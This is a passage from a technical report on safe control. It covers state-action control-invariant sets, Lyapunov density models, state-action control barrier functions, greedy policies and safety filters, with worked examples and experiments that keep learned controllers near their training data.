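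Projecting the lifted set always returns C. Lifting a projection may add pairs, because an invariant set of pairs can leave out safe actions. For example, the pairs (s, −s) with |s| ≤ 1 form a state-action control-invariant set in which each action leaves its state unchanged. This set has the same projection as the full lifted set but allows only one action per state.

Massiani and colleagues call these sets control constraints. They note that a designer can remove pairs from a control constraint as long as every state in its projection keeps at least one pair. If a state loses its last pair, the set may no longer be a control constraint. Without (1, −1), for example, the lifted set above would still contain (0.5, 0), which leads to the state 1, where no permitted action would remain. They also note that the union of two control constraints is a control constraint, just as the union of two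 control-invariant sets of states is control-invariant.

Limiting which pairs are allowed can make the invariant set much smaller. With the gentle data, familiar actions can offset the doubling by at most 0.2 per step, so the controller can use them to stay only within |s| ≤ 0.2. The largest invariant set of familiar pairs is therefore the set of pairs with |a| ≤ 0.2 and |2s + a| ≤ 0.2. Its projection onto the states is a fifth as long as the interval the controller could stay within using all its actions.

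### A Lyapunov function for every density level

To describe sets like these with a function, Kang and colleagues define a Lyapunov density model. This is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions for a given system and training distribution P:

- for every pair (s, a), some next action a' gives G(f(s, a), a') ≤ G(s, a);
- for every pair (s, a), G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

The first condition is the non-strict Lyapunov condition applied to state-action pairs, and any function that meets it is a state-action Lyapunov function. The second relates G to the negative log density of the data, which is low for common pairs and high for rare ones, so a pair with a low G must be common in the data.

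Together, the conditions guarantee that the controller can stay near the data if it starts from a pair with a low enough value of G. For a density threshold c, let ℓ = −log c. If G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, then by the first condition some next action a' gives G(s', a') ≤ ℓ. Repeating this argument at each step, as for a control Lyapunov function, shows that the sublevel set is state-action control-invariant. By the second condition, −log P ≤ G ≤ −log c throughout the set, so every pair in the set has density at least c. The proof works for any c, so a user can learn G first and decide afterwards how far from the data the controller may go.

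To see how G differs from the density itself, suppose that the recorded states cover |s| ≤ 3 evenly and that small actions are more common than large ones, with density proportional to e^(−|a|). Then −log P(s, a) is |a| + k inside the recorded range, where k is a constant of about 2.03. For pairs with |2s + a| ≤ 1, the function

G(s, a) = max(|a|, |2s + a|) + k

meets both conditions. It is never below |a| + k. After any such pair the controller can choose a' = −s', which holds the state at s' and gives the value |s'| + k. Since s' = 2s + a, this is no higher than G(s, a).

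At s = 0.5, the most common action is 0, but it leads to the state 1, where the controller must use −1, one of the rarest actions, at every step. The value of G for (0.5, 0) is therefore 1 + k. For (0.5, −0.5) it is 0.5 + k, because the state stays at 0.5 and the controller never needs an action rarer than −0.5. G ranks the action −0.5 first, even though 0 has the highest density.

For pairs with |2s + a| > 1 the state eventually leaves the recorded range, where the density is zero, so G has to be infinite. The formal definition requires a finite, continuous G for every pair, so in this example a function can meet the conditions only on the pairs from which the controller can stay near the data.

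A Lyapunov density model can also be too cautious, since its sublevel sets may leave out pairs from which the controller could have stayed above the threshold. Kang and colleagues call the model maximal if each sublevel set is as large as possible. They give a formula for it:

G*(s, a) = min over later actions of (max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)), starting from (s, a).

This is the negative log of the lowest density the system passes through under the best choice of later actions. The G in the example is maximal, because a controller limited to |a| ≤ ℓ can stay only within |s| ≤ ℓ. If the formula gives a continuous function, that function is the maximal Lyapunov density model. If no action changes the state, −log P is itself a Lyapunov density model, since repeating an action gives the same density forever.

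### Treating the pair as a larger state

Kang and colleagues prove their theorem directly. The following derivation is this report's own, and it shows that the conditions for state-action pairs are the conditions for states in another system.

Let z = (s, a) be the state of an enlarged system, and let its control input v be the next action. The dynamics are

z' = F(z, v) = (f(s, a), v).

The enlarged system first carries out the action stored in z and then stores v for the next step. The first condition of a Lyapunov density model becomes that, for every z, some v gives G(F(z, v)) ≤ G(z). This is the non-strict condition for a control Lyapunov function. Likewise, a state-action control-invariant set is an ordinary control-invariant set of the enlarged system.

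Results about control-invariant sets therefore apply to state-action pairs without new proofs. For example, a designer can use the backward iteration to find the largest invariant set of pairs.

The reachability value carries over too. If the constraint function is h(z) = −log P(s, a), the smallest achievable worst future value of h is G*, and the recursion from the previous section becomes

G*(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a' of G*(f(s, a), a')}.

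The same recursion works for a physical constraint, with h(s) in place of −log P(s, a). Wang and colleagues describe the resulting function as a lifted form of the reachability value, and they recover that value by optimising over the action. For the constraint |s| ≤ 3 in the running example, the function is max(|s|, |2s + a|) − 3 whenever |2s + a| ≤ 1. Apart from the constant −3, this is the same function we used to describe the lifted sets above.

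The enlarged system has more dimensions, which makes a grid even less practical. Kang and colleagues computed the maximal model for a system with two state variables and one input on a grid of about 4 million points in about a minute on a laptop. For the race-track vehicle, adding the two inputs to a grid with 100 points per axis would raise the memory for one copy from 80 gigabytes to 800 terabytes. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* that, for a learned function, the larger input space calls for a more expressive network and makes formal checking harder.

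### Back to a function of the state

Minimising G over the action gives a function of the state alone, V(s) = min over a of G(s, a). If a best action exists for each state, then V(s) ≤ ℓ exactly when some action gives G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, so the sublevel sets of V are the projections of the sublevel sets of G onto the state space.

V also inherits the non-strict Lyapunov condition from G. Let a* be an action with the lowest G in state s, so that G(s, a*) = V(s), and let s' = f(s, a*). By the condition on G, some next action a' gives G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a*). Therefore V(s') ≤ G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a*) = V(s).

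A control Lyapunov function also needs a target. Kang and colleagues prove that V supplies one under two further assumptions about the Lyapunov density model. G has to grow without limit as the pair moves away in any direction. It also has to reach its lowest value at a single pair (sₑ, aₑ), where sₑ is an equilibrium and aₑ is the action that holds it there. Under these assumptions,

W(s) = V(s) − G(sₑ, aₑ)

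is a control Lyapunov function. Subtracting the lowest value of G makes W zero at sₑ. At any other state every pair has a higher value, so W is positive there. W grows without limit because G does. Its continuity follows from that of G by Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on when the minimum of a continuous function changes continuously.

In the example with the recorded data, the action that minimises max(|a|, |2s + a|) is −s, so V(s) = |s| + k on |s| ≤ 1. The lowest value of G is k, at the pair (0, 0). Subtracting k from V leaves |s|, the control Lyapunov function from the previous section. Minimising max(|s|, |2s + a|) also gives |s|. Two different state-action functions can therefore have the same V, because V includes only the value of the best action in each state and doesn't show how bad the others are.

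The assumption of a single lowest pair matters when the data have no central point. Kang and colleagues computed an example in which the densest data form a ring around the origin and the system naturally rotates. The sublevel sets are also rings, and the controller can keep the system circling inside one. Because there is no single target state, V does not give a control Lyapunov function, but its sublevel sets are still control-invariant, which is enough to keep the system near the data.

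To go from states to pairs, a designer who has a control Lyapunov function W can use

G(s, a) = max{W(s), W(f(s, a))}.

After any pair, some next action keeps W from rising above W(s'). With that action, the new value of G is W(s'), which is no higher than the old one. Minimising this G over actions returns W. The formula helps in understanding what a learned function should look like, but it does not replace learning because it requires the dynamics.

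### Certifying a single set

The state-action control barrier function starts from a physical constraint instead of a data distribution. According to *State-action control barrier functions*, it consists of a continuous function G(s, a) together with a safe set C of states, and the two have to meet three conditions:

- C is not empty, and every state in it meets the constraint;
- in every state of C, some available action has G(s, a) ≤ 0;
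- in every state of C, each action with G(s, a) ≤ 0 leads to a next state in C.

The second condition ensures that the filter always finds an action, and the third ensures that any action it accepts is safe. So if the system starts in C and the controller always takes an accepted action, the system stays in C.

If B is a control barrier function, then G(s, a) = B(f(s, a)) is a state-action control barrier function, with C as the set of states where B(s) ≤ 0. The states in C meet the constraint by the definition of B. C is control-invariant, so each of its states has an action with G(s, a) ≤ 0. Any action with G(s, a) ≤ 0 leads to a state in C, because G(s, a) is the value of B at the next state. In the running example, B(s) = |s| − 1 gives G(s, a) = |2s + a| − 1.

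The definition lists C separately because G alone may not determine it. In the system s' = a, each action sets the next state directly. With the same limits |a| ≤ 1 and |s| ≤ 3, the function G(s, a) = |a| − 1 is a state-action control barrier function with C given by |s| ≤ 1. However, G is also non-positive for the pair (5, 0), whose state already breaks the constraint. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring the constraint to hold wherever G(s, a) ≤ 0. Their only other condition applies the state-action Lyapunov argument at one level, requiring that after every pair with G(s, a) ≤ 0, some next action again gives a value of at most zero.

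The main difference is that every sublevel set of a state-action Lyapunov function is invariant, while for a state-action control barrier function only the pairs with s in C and G(s, a) ≤ 0 have to form an invariant set. For example, if G(s, a) = |2s + a| − 1, raising the level from 0 to 2 would admit the pair (1, 1), which leads to the state 3, and from there every action leads to a state of at least 5.

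The weaker requirement is also easier to meet. In the running example, no Lyapunov density model can be finite everywhere, as shown above, but the barrier function |2s + a| − 1 is finite for every pair. It gives no guarantee about what happens outside C.

A state-action Lyapunov function yields a barrier function at any level ℓ that is low enough. The barrier function is G − ℓ, and C is the set of states with V(s) ≤ ℓ. The first condition holds if C is not empty and all its states meet the constraint. The second follows from the definition of V. The third holds because if G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, then some action a' at the next state s' has G(s', a') ≤ ℓ, so V(s') ≤ ℓ and s' is in C.

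Some functions meet both definitions. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* considers the recursion

G(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a' of G(f(s, a), a')}

and proves that any solution is a state-action control barrier function, provided it is non-positive for at least one pair. The recursion can have several solutions, and the smallest has the largest safe set. Any solution also satisfies the Lyapunov condition, because the minimum on the right-hand side is never greater than G(s, a).

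### How many safe actions are left

Robotics researchers had studied safe pairs before either of these definitions appeared. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used them to compare mechanical designs. They studied spring-mass models of running and a simulated one-legged robot, and measured robustness by the set of pairs from which the system can avoid failure. That set does not depend on the policy, so a designer can compare two legs before writing a controller for either. In both case studies, a nonlinear effective stiffness made the system more robust.

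*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines the viable set as all state-action pairs whose next state is in the viability kernel, the largest control-invariant set that avoids failure, so the viable set is the lifted kernel. Its example is a spaceship that hovers above the ground in one of a few discrete positions and can fall or use one of two thruster settings. Gravity is stronger near the ground. In the position just above a crash, the ship has not failed, but no thruster setting can save it. One position higher, exactly one of the three actions avoids a crash, and the ship can no longer climb back up.

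Their safety measure counts the safe actions in each state, or measures their total length if the actions are continuous. In the running example it is 2 − 2|s| on |s| ≤ 1, which falls from 2 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 0.5 and 0.4 at s = 0.8. At s = 0.8, a controller that aims for the action −0.8 can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction and still reach a state in the interval. At s = 1 the measure is zero even though one safe action exists, because a single point has no length. The measure of a state-action pair is the measure of the state it leads to, and Heim and colleagues learn this version from samples.

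High values are safe here, but the negative of the measure is not always a state-action Lyapunov function. Heim and colleagues claim that a system that reaches a state with a measure above some level can stay above that level indefinitely. This is true in the running example but not in general. Suppose that a state has three safe actions, all of which lead to a second state where the only safe action is to stay there. The measure then drops from 3 to 1 whichever safe action the controller takes. With discrete actions, the claim does hold at level zero, because the states with at least one safe action form the viability kernel. A designer who wants a larger margin still has to check that the set of states above the chosen level is invariant.

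### Which unsafe pairs a constraint must exclude

A filter with a fixed nominal policy may not need to know the set of safe pairs accurately. Massiani and colleagues consider a filter that takes the nominal action π(s) and applies the closest action allowed by some set K. To give the same result as the full viable set, K has to contain the safe action closest to π(s) in each state. It also has to exclude what they call the critical set, the unsafe pairs whose action is at least as close to π(s) as the closest safe one.

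Since K contains the closest safe action, the filter never picks anything farther away. K also excludes the critical set, which contains every unsafe action that is equally close or closer. The filter must therefore choose a closest safe action.

In the running example, let the nominal policy be a = 0. At s = 0.8, the closest safe action is −0.6. The actions above −0.6 and up to 0.6 are critical because the filter might choose them if K included them. The actions above 0.6 are also unsafe, but the filter never chooses them because −0.6 is closer to 0. K could therefore wrongly include every action above 0.7 without affecting the system. Such a K is neither state-action control-invariant nor a subset of the viable set.

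This tolerance disappears if the nominal policy changes. If the nominal action were a = 1, the same K would allow it at s = 0.8, and the next state would be 2.6. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the policy, and that it is unclear how much data a learner needs when its policy keeps changing. They also tested a nominal policy that picks actions uniformly at random, for which every action that leads out of the kernel is critical. After 197 samples, the learned set was 9% smaller than the true viable set, compared with 43% in their experiment with a fixed linear policy. The gap was smaller because the random policy kept trying actions at the limits of what was safe in every state.

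## When does a greedy policy provably stay inside the safe set?

A greedy policy takes an action a* with the lowest G(s, a) in the current state. If G is a state-action Lyapunov function, V cannot rise after a greedy action, as the derivation of the Lyapunov condition for V showed:

V(s') ≤ G(s, a*) = V(s), where s' = f(s, a*).

If the system starts with V(s) ≤ ℓ, the same argument applies at every later state, so the set of states with V(s) ≤ ℓ is forward-invariant under the greedy policy.

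For this to keep a real system safe, six conditions have to hold:

- after every pair with G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, some next action gives a value no higher;
- in every state of the set, some action attains the minimum of G;
- the starting state has V(s) ≤ ℓ;
- the real system follows f, without noise;
- the controller finds the minimum exactly;
- every state with V(s) ≤ ℓ meets the constraint.

A designer can relax the Lyapunov condition slightly by requiring only that the next action give a value of at most ℓ. V may then rise inside the set, but the system still can't leave. A greedy policy is therefore also safe with a state-action control barrier function if the system starts in the function's safe set C.

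### Dropping the conditions one at a time

If G(s, a) = |s| and ℓ = 2 in the running example, s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1, then all actions tie because G ignores the action. Even if the controller chooses the best one, −1, the state goes from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3, which is outside the set. The Lyapunov condition fails at 1.5 because the pair (1.5, −1) has value 1.5 and every pair at the next state has value 2.

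Lowering ℓ to 1 gives a control-invariant set of states, but the greedy policy is still unsafe. At s = 0.5 it may choose a = 1, which moves the state to 2. Using G(s, a) = max(|s|, |2s + a|) instead fixes this, because its value depends on where the action leads.

Discounting can break the Lyapunov condition too. With a cost of 1 per violation and γ = 0.9, the lowest total cost rises from 7.29 at s = 1.5 to 8.1 at s = 2. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to the discounted form of the reachability recursion.

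The minimum may not exist if the set of actions is open. Suppose the motor can approach full power but never reach it, so |a| < 1. At s = 1, max(|s|, |2s + a|) can get as close to 1 as we like, but every action leads to a state above 1. If G is continuous and the set of actions is closed and bounded, the minimum always exists.

Kang and colleagues use their ring-shaped data to show why the starting state matters. They started the greedy policy from a state outside the chosen sublevel set, although the starting state-action pair was common enough in the data to pass the density threshold. The system inevitably left the dense region.

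Noise is most dangerous at the edge of the safe set. At s = 1 the only safe action is −1, and an error of 0.01 in that action gives a next state of 1.01. Even with the best action at every later step, the excess over 1 doubles each time, and eight steps later the state is 3.56, which violates the constraint |s| ≤ 3. A margin at the edge would absorb errors up to some size, but this set has none.

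Finally, suppose the constraint were |s| ≤ 0.5 and the designer kept ℓ = 1. At s = 0.8, the greedy action −0.8 keeps the state at 0.8, so the system stays in the sublevel set but violates the constraint at every step.

### Ties and jumps

With G(s, a) = max(|s|, |2s + a|), the greedy action is often not unique. At s = 0.8, every action from −1 to −0.8 gives the lowest value, 0.8. The proof holds for any of them, so with exact actions the controller can break ties arbitrarily.

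How a greedy policy breaks ties matters a good deal when there are small errors. Suppose that every action comes out 0.01 too high and the system starts at 0.8. Two greedy policies minimise the same function exactly but break ties differently. The first favours a = −s, which is meant to hold the state still. The state instead rises by 0.01 per step, reaches 1 after 20 steps and breaks the constraint on the 28th. The second gains some margin by choosing the tied action that brings the next state closest to zero. The state then goes to 0.61, 0.23 and 0.01, where it stays.

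A greedy policy may also jump, for example between going left and going right around an obstacle. As with control Lyapunov functions in discrete time, the proof doesn't require a continuous policy, though jumps may wear the motors or make a passenger uncomfortable.

### Safe actions that are not greedy

Taking a greedy action is sufficient for safety but not necessary. After any action with G(s, a) ≤ ℓ, the Lyapunov condition ensures that V(s') ≤ ℓ, so at least one action a' at the next step satisfies G(s', a') ≤ ℓ. This property is called recursive feasibility. In the running example with ℓ = 1, the greedy actions at s = 0.5 are those from −1 to −0.5, but all actions from −1 to 0 satisfy G(s, a) ≤ 1.

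A safety filter makes use of this freedom. For a proposed action a₀, the standard filter that *FAITH* (2026) describes for state-action functions solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² over a, subject to G(s, a) ≤ ℓ.

The safety proof depends only on the test, so the objective can be a different function. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* uses a separate function that measures performance. Kang and colleagues apply the test to every state-action pair in a short plan. Their controller carries out the plan's first action and then plans again.

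The filter and the greedy policy can take the system to different states. Suppose the proposed action is always 0 and the system starts at 0.3. The filter accepts the first 0, which moves the state to 0.6, then changes the second to −0.2, which moves the state to 1. From then on it has to apply −1 at every step, with no room for error. Either greedy policy above would have kept the state at 0.3 or below.

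A designer can choose something in between by requiring each action to preserve part of the current margin, ℓ − V(s). For a function β, the test becomes

ℓ − G(s, a) ≥ β(ℓ − V(s)).

The greedy action leaves exactly the current margin r, so it always passes if β(r) ≤ r. Wang and colleagues require this of the adjustable function in their state-action filter. With β(r) = r/2, a system that starts at 0.8 with a proposed action of 0 moves to 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, approaching the edge at 1 without reaching it.

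Another design is the last-resort filter, which *Safety with Agency* uses for comparison. It leaves the proposed action unchanged while V(s) is below the critical level and switches fully to the greedy action when V(s) reaches that level. As stated, the rule depends only on V(s), so with discrete steps it can switch too late. In the running example, s = 0.9 is inside the set, so the filter would accept a proposed action of 0. The next state would be 1.8, from which the controller can't recover. A test of the state-action pair would reject this action, since max(0.9, 1.8) is above 1.

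Even with the corrected test, the filter switches abruptly to the greedy action. At s = 0.8, it would accept −0.6 but replace −0.59 with an action between −1 and −0.8. The least-change filter would replace −0.59 with −0.6. Its output here is continuous but has a kink where it starts to intervene, and *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that most variants of the standard filter keep this non-smooth switching. *Safety with Agency* reports that 83 participants in a racing-simulator study felt more in control and more comfortable with its smoother filter than with a conventional one, and that safety was at least as good.

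The greedy policy has one advantage over the filter outside the safe set. At s = 1.01 no action passes the test, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. *FAITH* points out that the filter then does not identify the least harmful action. The greedy policy still returns −1, which here delays the violation for as long as possible. It is a sensible fallback, but it does not guarantee recovery.

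### When the controller only approximates the minimum

Finding the action that exactly minimises G at every step is difficult when actions are continuous and high-dimensional. Kang and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, the policy network, to output actions with low values of G, but they assume exact minimisation in their theoretical analysis.

The network's action μ(s) need not be greedy to be safe, as long as G(s, μ(s)) ≤ ℓ. At s = 0.8 in the running example, an output of −0.7 leads to 0.9 and is safe, while −0.5 leads to 1.1 and is not. If the network always comes within η of the minimum, V can rise by at most η per step. Starting from V = 0.8 with η = 0.01, the system is guaranteed to stay in the set for 20 steps, but not for longer.

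The tolerance is zero at the edge, where −1 is the only safe action. Many policy networks end in a squashing function whose output approaches the action limit but never reaches it, so they cannot output −1.

A controller can check the network's action before using it. Li and colleagues use the fact that the value of any action is an upper bound on the minimum over all actions, so if the network's action passes, a passing action exists. If it fails, another action may still pass.

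Searching among random actions has the same limitation. At s = 0.99, only the actions from −1 to −0.98 pass, which is 1% of the available range. A controller that tries 100 uniformly random actions has a 37% chance of finding none that pass.

An imperfect network doesn't necessarily make the learned function invalid, however. Kang and colleagues also use the network's action when they update G. Suppose that, without discounting, G satisfies the resulting recursion exactly for every pair:

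G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), G(s', μ(s'))}.

Then μ(s') is a next action with a value no higher than G(s, a), so the Lyapunov condition holds. A system that starts at a state with G(s, μ(s)) ≤ ℓ and follows μ stays near the data, whether or not μ is greedy. A poor μ may make the sublevel sets smaller than necessary. The argument holds only if the controller uses the same μ for which it learned G, or chooses actions greedily.

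### Staying inside without reaching the goal

Forward invariance does not require progress toward the goal. In the running example, the state never changes under the greedy policy a = −s. Designers often use a nominal controller to pursue the goal and add a safety filter to enforce the constraint, but the combination may fail to reach the goal even when the nominal controller would reach it alone.

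Most results on this problem concern continuous-time, control-affine systems and filters based on barrier functions of the state. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that controllers combining Lyapunov and barrier conditions can create new equilibria to which the system may converge. This can happen even for a linear system with a single convex obstacle.

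Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that, for a filter without the Lyapunov condition, these unwanted equilibria lie only on the boundary of the safe set. At such a point, the nominal controller would take the system out of the set, and the filter's correction cancels the system's motion completely.

Suppose a robot in the plane can move in any direction and its nominal controller heads straight for the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (3, 0). A robot that starts at (6, 0) reaches the obstacle at (4, 0) and stops, because the filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is all of it. A robot that starts slightly to one side keeps a small sideways velocity and slides round the obstacle. The equilibrium at (4, 0) is therefore a saddle point, and only robots that start exactly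 on the x-axis, to the right of the obstacle, end up there.

A dent in the obstacle can turn this into a trap. Mestres and colleagues give an example with the same kind of robot and a peanut-shaped obstacle across its path. Robots that arrive near the dent slide into it and stay there.

More surprisingly, a trap can occur with no obstacle at all. In another of their examples, the safe set is a disc with centre (0, 2) and radius √10, and the nominal velocity at (x, y) is

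(−5x + 8y, −2x + 3y).

Without the filter, this controller brings every state to the origin, but some paths leave the disc on the way. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the nominal velocity is (9, 3), which points directly away from the centre, so the filter cancels all of it. Nearby states on the edge move along it towards (3, 3), so this point attracts the filtered system even though the origin is inside the same convex set.

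For systems in the plane, Mestres and colleagues can also count these points if each is either a saddle or stable. With one bounded obstacle, saddles always outnumber stable unwanted equilibria by exactly one, so at least one unwanted equilibrium exists. With a bounded, connected safe set, the two numbers are equal and may both be zero. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a single unstable equilibrium is the best possible outcome when the safe set has a hole. Changing the nominal controller or barrier function can shrink the region from which the system converges to a stable unwanted equilibrium, but it can't always remove that equilibrium. Mestres and colleagues found a system and obstacle for which one exists under every stabilising linear controller.

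The system may also never come to rest. Mestres and colleagues construct an example with three state variables that has a limit cycle, a trajectory that repeats forever. The unfiltered system would settle at the origin, but a spherical obstacle is in the way, and the filtered state circles on the far side of the sphere. They also show that with two state variables, a designer can rule out limit cycles by letting the state approach the boundary quickly enough.

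In other cases the state grows without bound. Mestres and colleagues derive conditions for this that cover a simple system with state (x, y), dynamics ẋ = x + y and ẏ = a, and the constraint y ≥ −1. If x is above 1, then x + y is positive for every permitted y, so x increases for ever. A nominal controller could bring x back by pushing y below −1, but the filter prevents this. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) draws attention to this kind of failure, in which a filter protects the constrained quantity but destabilises the rest of the system.

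Adding a Lyapunov condition to the filter does not fully solve the problem. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres and Mousavi, 2026) reports that an earlier design of this kind has a different set of unwanted equilibria, and that its stability proof covers only states near the target. For filters with several constraints, *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) observes that earlier work examined whether one action can satisfy all the constraints at once, but not where the system ends up.

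It is also hard to know in advance which starting states are affected. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) notes that existing conditions for global stability do not identify these states, and studies the question for linear systems in the plane.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the safe set is a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function for the nominal system, the filter never intervenes and every state in the set goes to the target. In the running example, the policy a = −1.5s is a discrete-time counterpart, since a filter for the interval |s| ≤ 2/3 would never change its actions. This interval excludes the states with 2/3 < |s| ≤ 1, where the system could also have stayed safe.

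## How can a learned function keep a controller near its training data?

The guarantees for the greedy policy and the safety filter hold for any valid function G(s, a), however the designer obtained it. Kang and colleagues learn one, the Lyapunov density model, from recorded transitions so that the controller can keep to state-action pairs that are common in the data. A density threshold alone is a one-step check, and it can fail even when the designer knows the density and the dynamics exactly.

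### A corridor with an unfamiliar end

Kang and colleagues show this with a system whose states and actions are whole numbers and whose dynamics are s' = s + a. They give a version for every planning horizon, and the numbers below use a horizon of three steps.

In an example game, every player starts at 0 and contributes four state-action pairs to the data. Half of the players walk left to −3, one step at a time, and stay there with the action 0. The other half walk right to 3, one step at a time, and then take one of the hundred actions 0 to 99 at random. Each pair along the way has probability 1/8, and so does (−3, 0). At state 3, the same probability is spread over all the actions, so each has only 1/800. No other pair occurs in the data.

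Suppose the reward for each step equals the action, and the planner may use only pairs with a probability of at least 1/8. From 0, three steps to the right use the pairs (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), which all meet this threshold. Three steps to the left are also allowed, but they earn −3 instead of 3, so the planner goes right.

At state 1 the controller plans again. A three-step plan now includes a pair at state 3, where no action meets the threshold, so the planner detects the problem, but too late. The only recorded action at states 1 and 2 is another step to the right, so the controller either leaves the data at once or continues to state 3, where every recorded action is a hundred times rarer than the threshold allows.

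Looking four steps ahead would solve the problem in this corridor, but not in a longer one. Kang and colleagues prove that for any horizon and any level of rarity, there is a data distribution for which the planner ends up in a state where every action is at least that rare. They note that planners with learned models often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, because longer plans take more computation and accumulate prediction errors.

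### Passing the warning back

The maximal Lyapunov density model avoids this mistake because its value for a pair, G(s, a), reflects the lowest density along the best path from that pair. In the corridor, G is log 8 (about 2.1) for every recorded pair on the way left and log 800 (about 6.7) for every step to the right, including the step from 0 to 1.

To compute G, we can start with E(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeatedly apply the recursion for the maximal model as a backup, now with a discount factor γ:

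G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), γ · min over a' of G(f(s, a), a')}.

With γ = 1, the values in the corridor change as follows:

| Pair | Start | 1 backup | 2 backups | 3 backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 |
| (−2, −1) | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 |
| (−1, −1) | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 |
| (0, −1) | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 |
| (0, 1) | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 800 |
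| (1, 1) | log 8 | log 8 | log 800 | log 800 |
| (2, 1) | log 8 | log 800 | log 800 | log 800 |
| (3, 0) | log 800 | log 800 | log 800 | log 800 |

If even the best next state-action pair has a higher value than the current one, the controller can't stay at the current density, so the backup raises the current pair's value to match. Each backup carries the increase back by one state. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022), a plain-language account of the method, describes the pairs whose values rise as irrecoverable at their old level.

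After three backups, a controller that requires G(s, a) ≤ log 8 rejects the step from 0 to 1 without planning ahead. It goes left and gives up the reward on the right because it has too little data about the right end. Nothing in the example makes that end dangerous.

The same function works for other thresholds. At the level log 800, the controller may go right, but once it reaches state 3 it must choose action 0 and stay there. Actions 1 to 99 lead to unrecorded states, so the first backup raises their values to infinity. A density threshold of 1/800 would accept all hundred actions. A planner that looks one step ahead would then choose action 99 for its reward and land at state 102, far outside the data.

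After k backups, G covers the pair itself and the next k steps. Kang and colleagues prove this for γ = 1 and show that the values never decrease from one backup to the next and never exceed the maximal model. The values therefore converge wherever the maximal model is finite. Kang and colleagues then take the limit to be the maximal model itself, but that step needs a compactness condition like the one for the backward iteration. The corridor meets this condition because only finitely many pairs have nonzero probability.

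How much freedom the maximal model leaves the controller depends on how the data were generated. Kang and colleagues compare two datasets for a system with two state variables that spirals away from the origin without control. In one dataset, the actions are scattered around zero. The common actions are too weak to stop the spiral except near the origin, so the sublevel set for a high density is very small. The other dataset comes from a noisy controller whose common actions already stabilise the system, so the sublevel set keeps most of the volume of the dense region.

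### Training on recorded transitions

In the corridor example we know both the probabilities and the dynamics, but with real data the designer has to estimate the density and has no formula for f.

Kang and colleagues first fit E(s, a) with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns an invertible map between the data and a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, so it can compute a density for any pair. They then train G and a policy network μ with a standard actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. In such methods, a critic network learns the long-run value of actions, and an actor network learns to choose actions that the critic rates well. Here G is the critic, and μ is the actor, which learns to choose actions with low values of G.

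Each training step uses a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, s') and makes two adjustments:

- it moves G(s, a) towards max{E(s, a), γ · G(s', μ(s'))};
- it changes μ so that G(s, μ(s)) becomes lower.

The record already contains the next state, so the backup doesn't need a dynamics model. It uses the policy network's action instead of computing the exact minimum over actions.

The main danger is a form of model exploitation. If G is too low for an action that isn't in the training data, the policy network is likely to choose that action, and the backup then copies the error to the previous state-action pair.

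Kang and colleagues train two versions of G and use the higher value in the backup. They compute these values with slowly changing copies of the networks to make training more stable. They also add a conservative penalty that raises G for sampled actions, while the recorded transitions keep it steady for familiar ones. The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, with its sign reversed because low values of G are better.

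Anyone who implements the penalty should check the sign carefully. The printed formula is

−β · log(sum over a of exp G(s, a)),

where β is a positive weight. Minimising it raises G most for actions whose values are already high. The exact mirror image of the original penalty would have exp(−G) inside the sum and a positive sign in front, and would mainly raise values that are suspiciously low. The appendix switches between sign conventions elsewhere, so the printed formula may not match what the experiments used.

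### Planning under the constraint

Kang and colleagues use the learned G, which encodes no task objective, to restrict a planner that has its own dynamics model fitted to the same data. The planner searches for a sequence of H actions with the highest predicted reward, subject to G(s, a) ≤ −log c at every step, where c is the lowest density that the user accepts.

All the experiments use H = 1. The planner samples 1,024 random actions (8,000 in one task), discards those that fail the test, and takes the remaining action with the best predicted reward. If none passes, the policy network chooses the action. With H = 1, the test involves only the current state and the proposed action, so errors in the dynamics model can lower the reward but can't affect the test.

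### Tests on a hopper, a lander and a simulated patient

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems:

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Recorded transitions | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | 1 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | 1 |
| Glucose control | 2 | 1 | 1 million | 0.9 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop to a given position. The lander has to touch down on a landing pad whose position varies. For both tasks, the data came from trained experts that headed for random goals, with noise in their actions to widen the data's coverage. The controller can't simply copy the experts, because it has to reach a particular goal. In the third task, the controller doses insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140, and the data came from a conventional feedback controller with the same target.

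The three baselines used the same planner with a threshold on the flow's density, a limit on the disagreement between five dynamics models, or no constraint. The density and ensemble baselines also had trained fallback policies for when no sampled action met the constraint. Each task used five random seeds.

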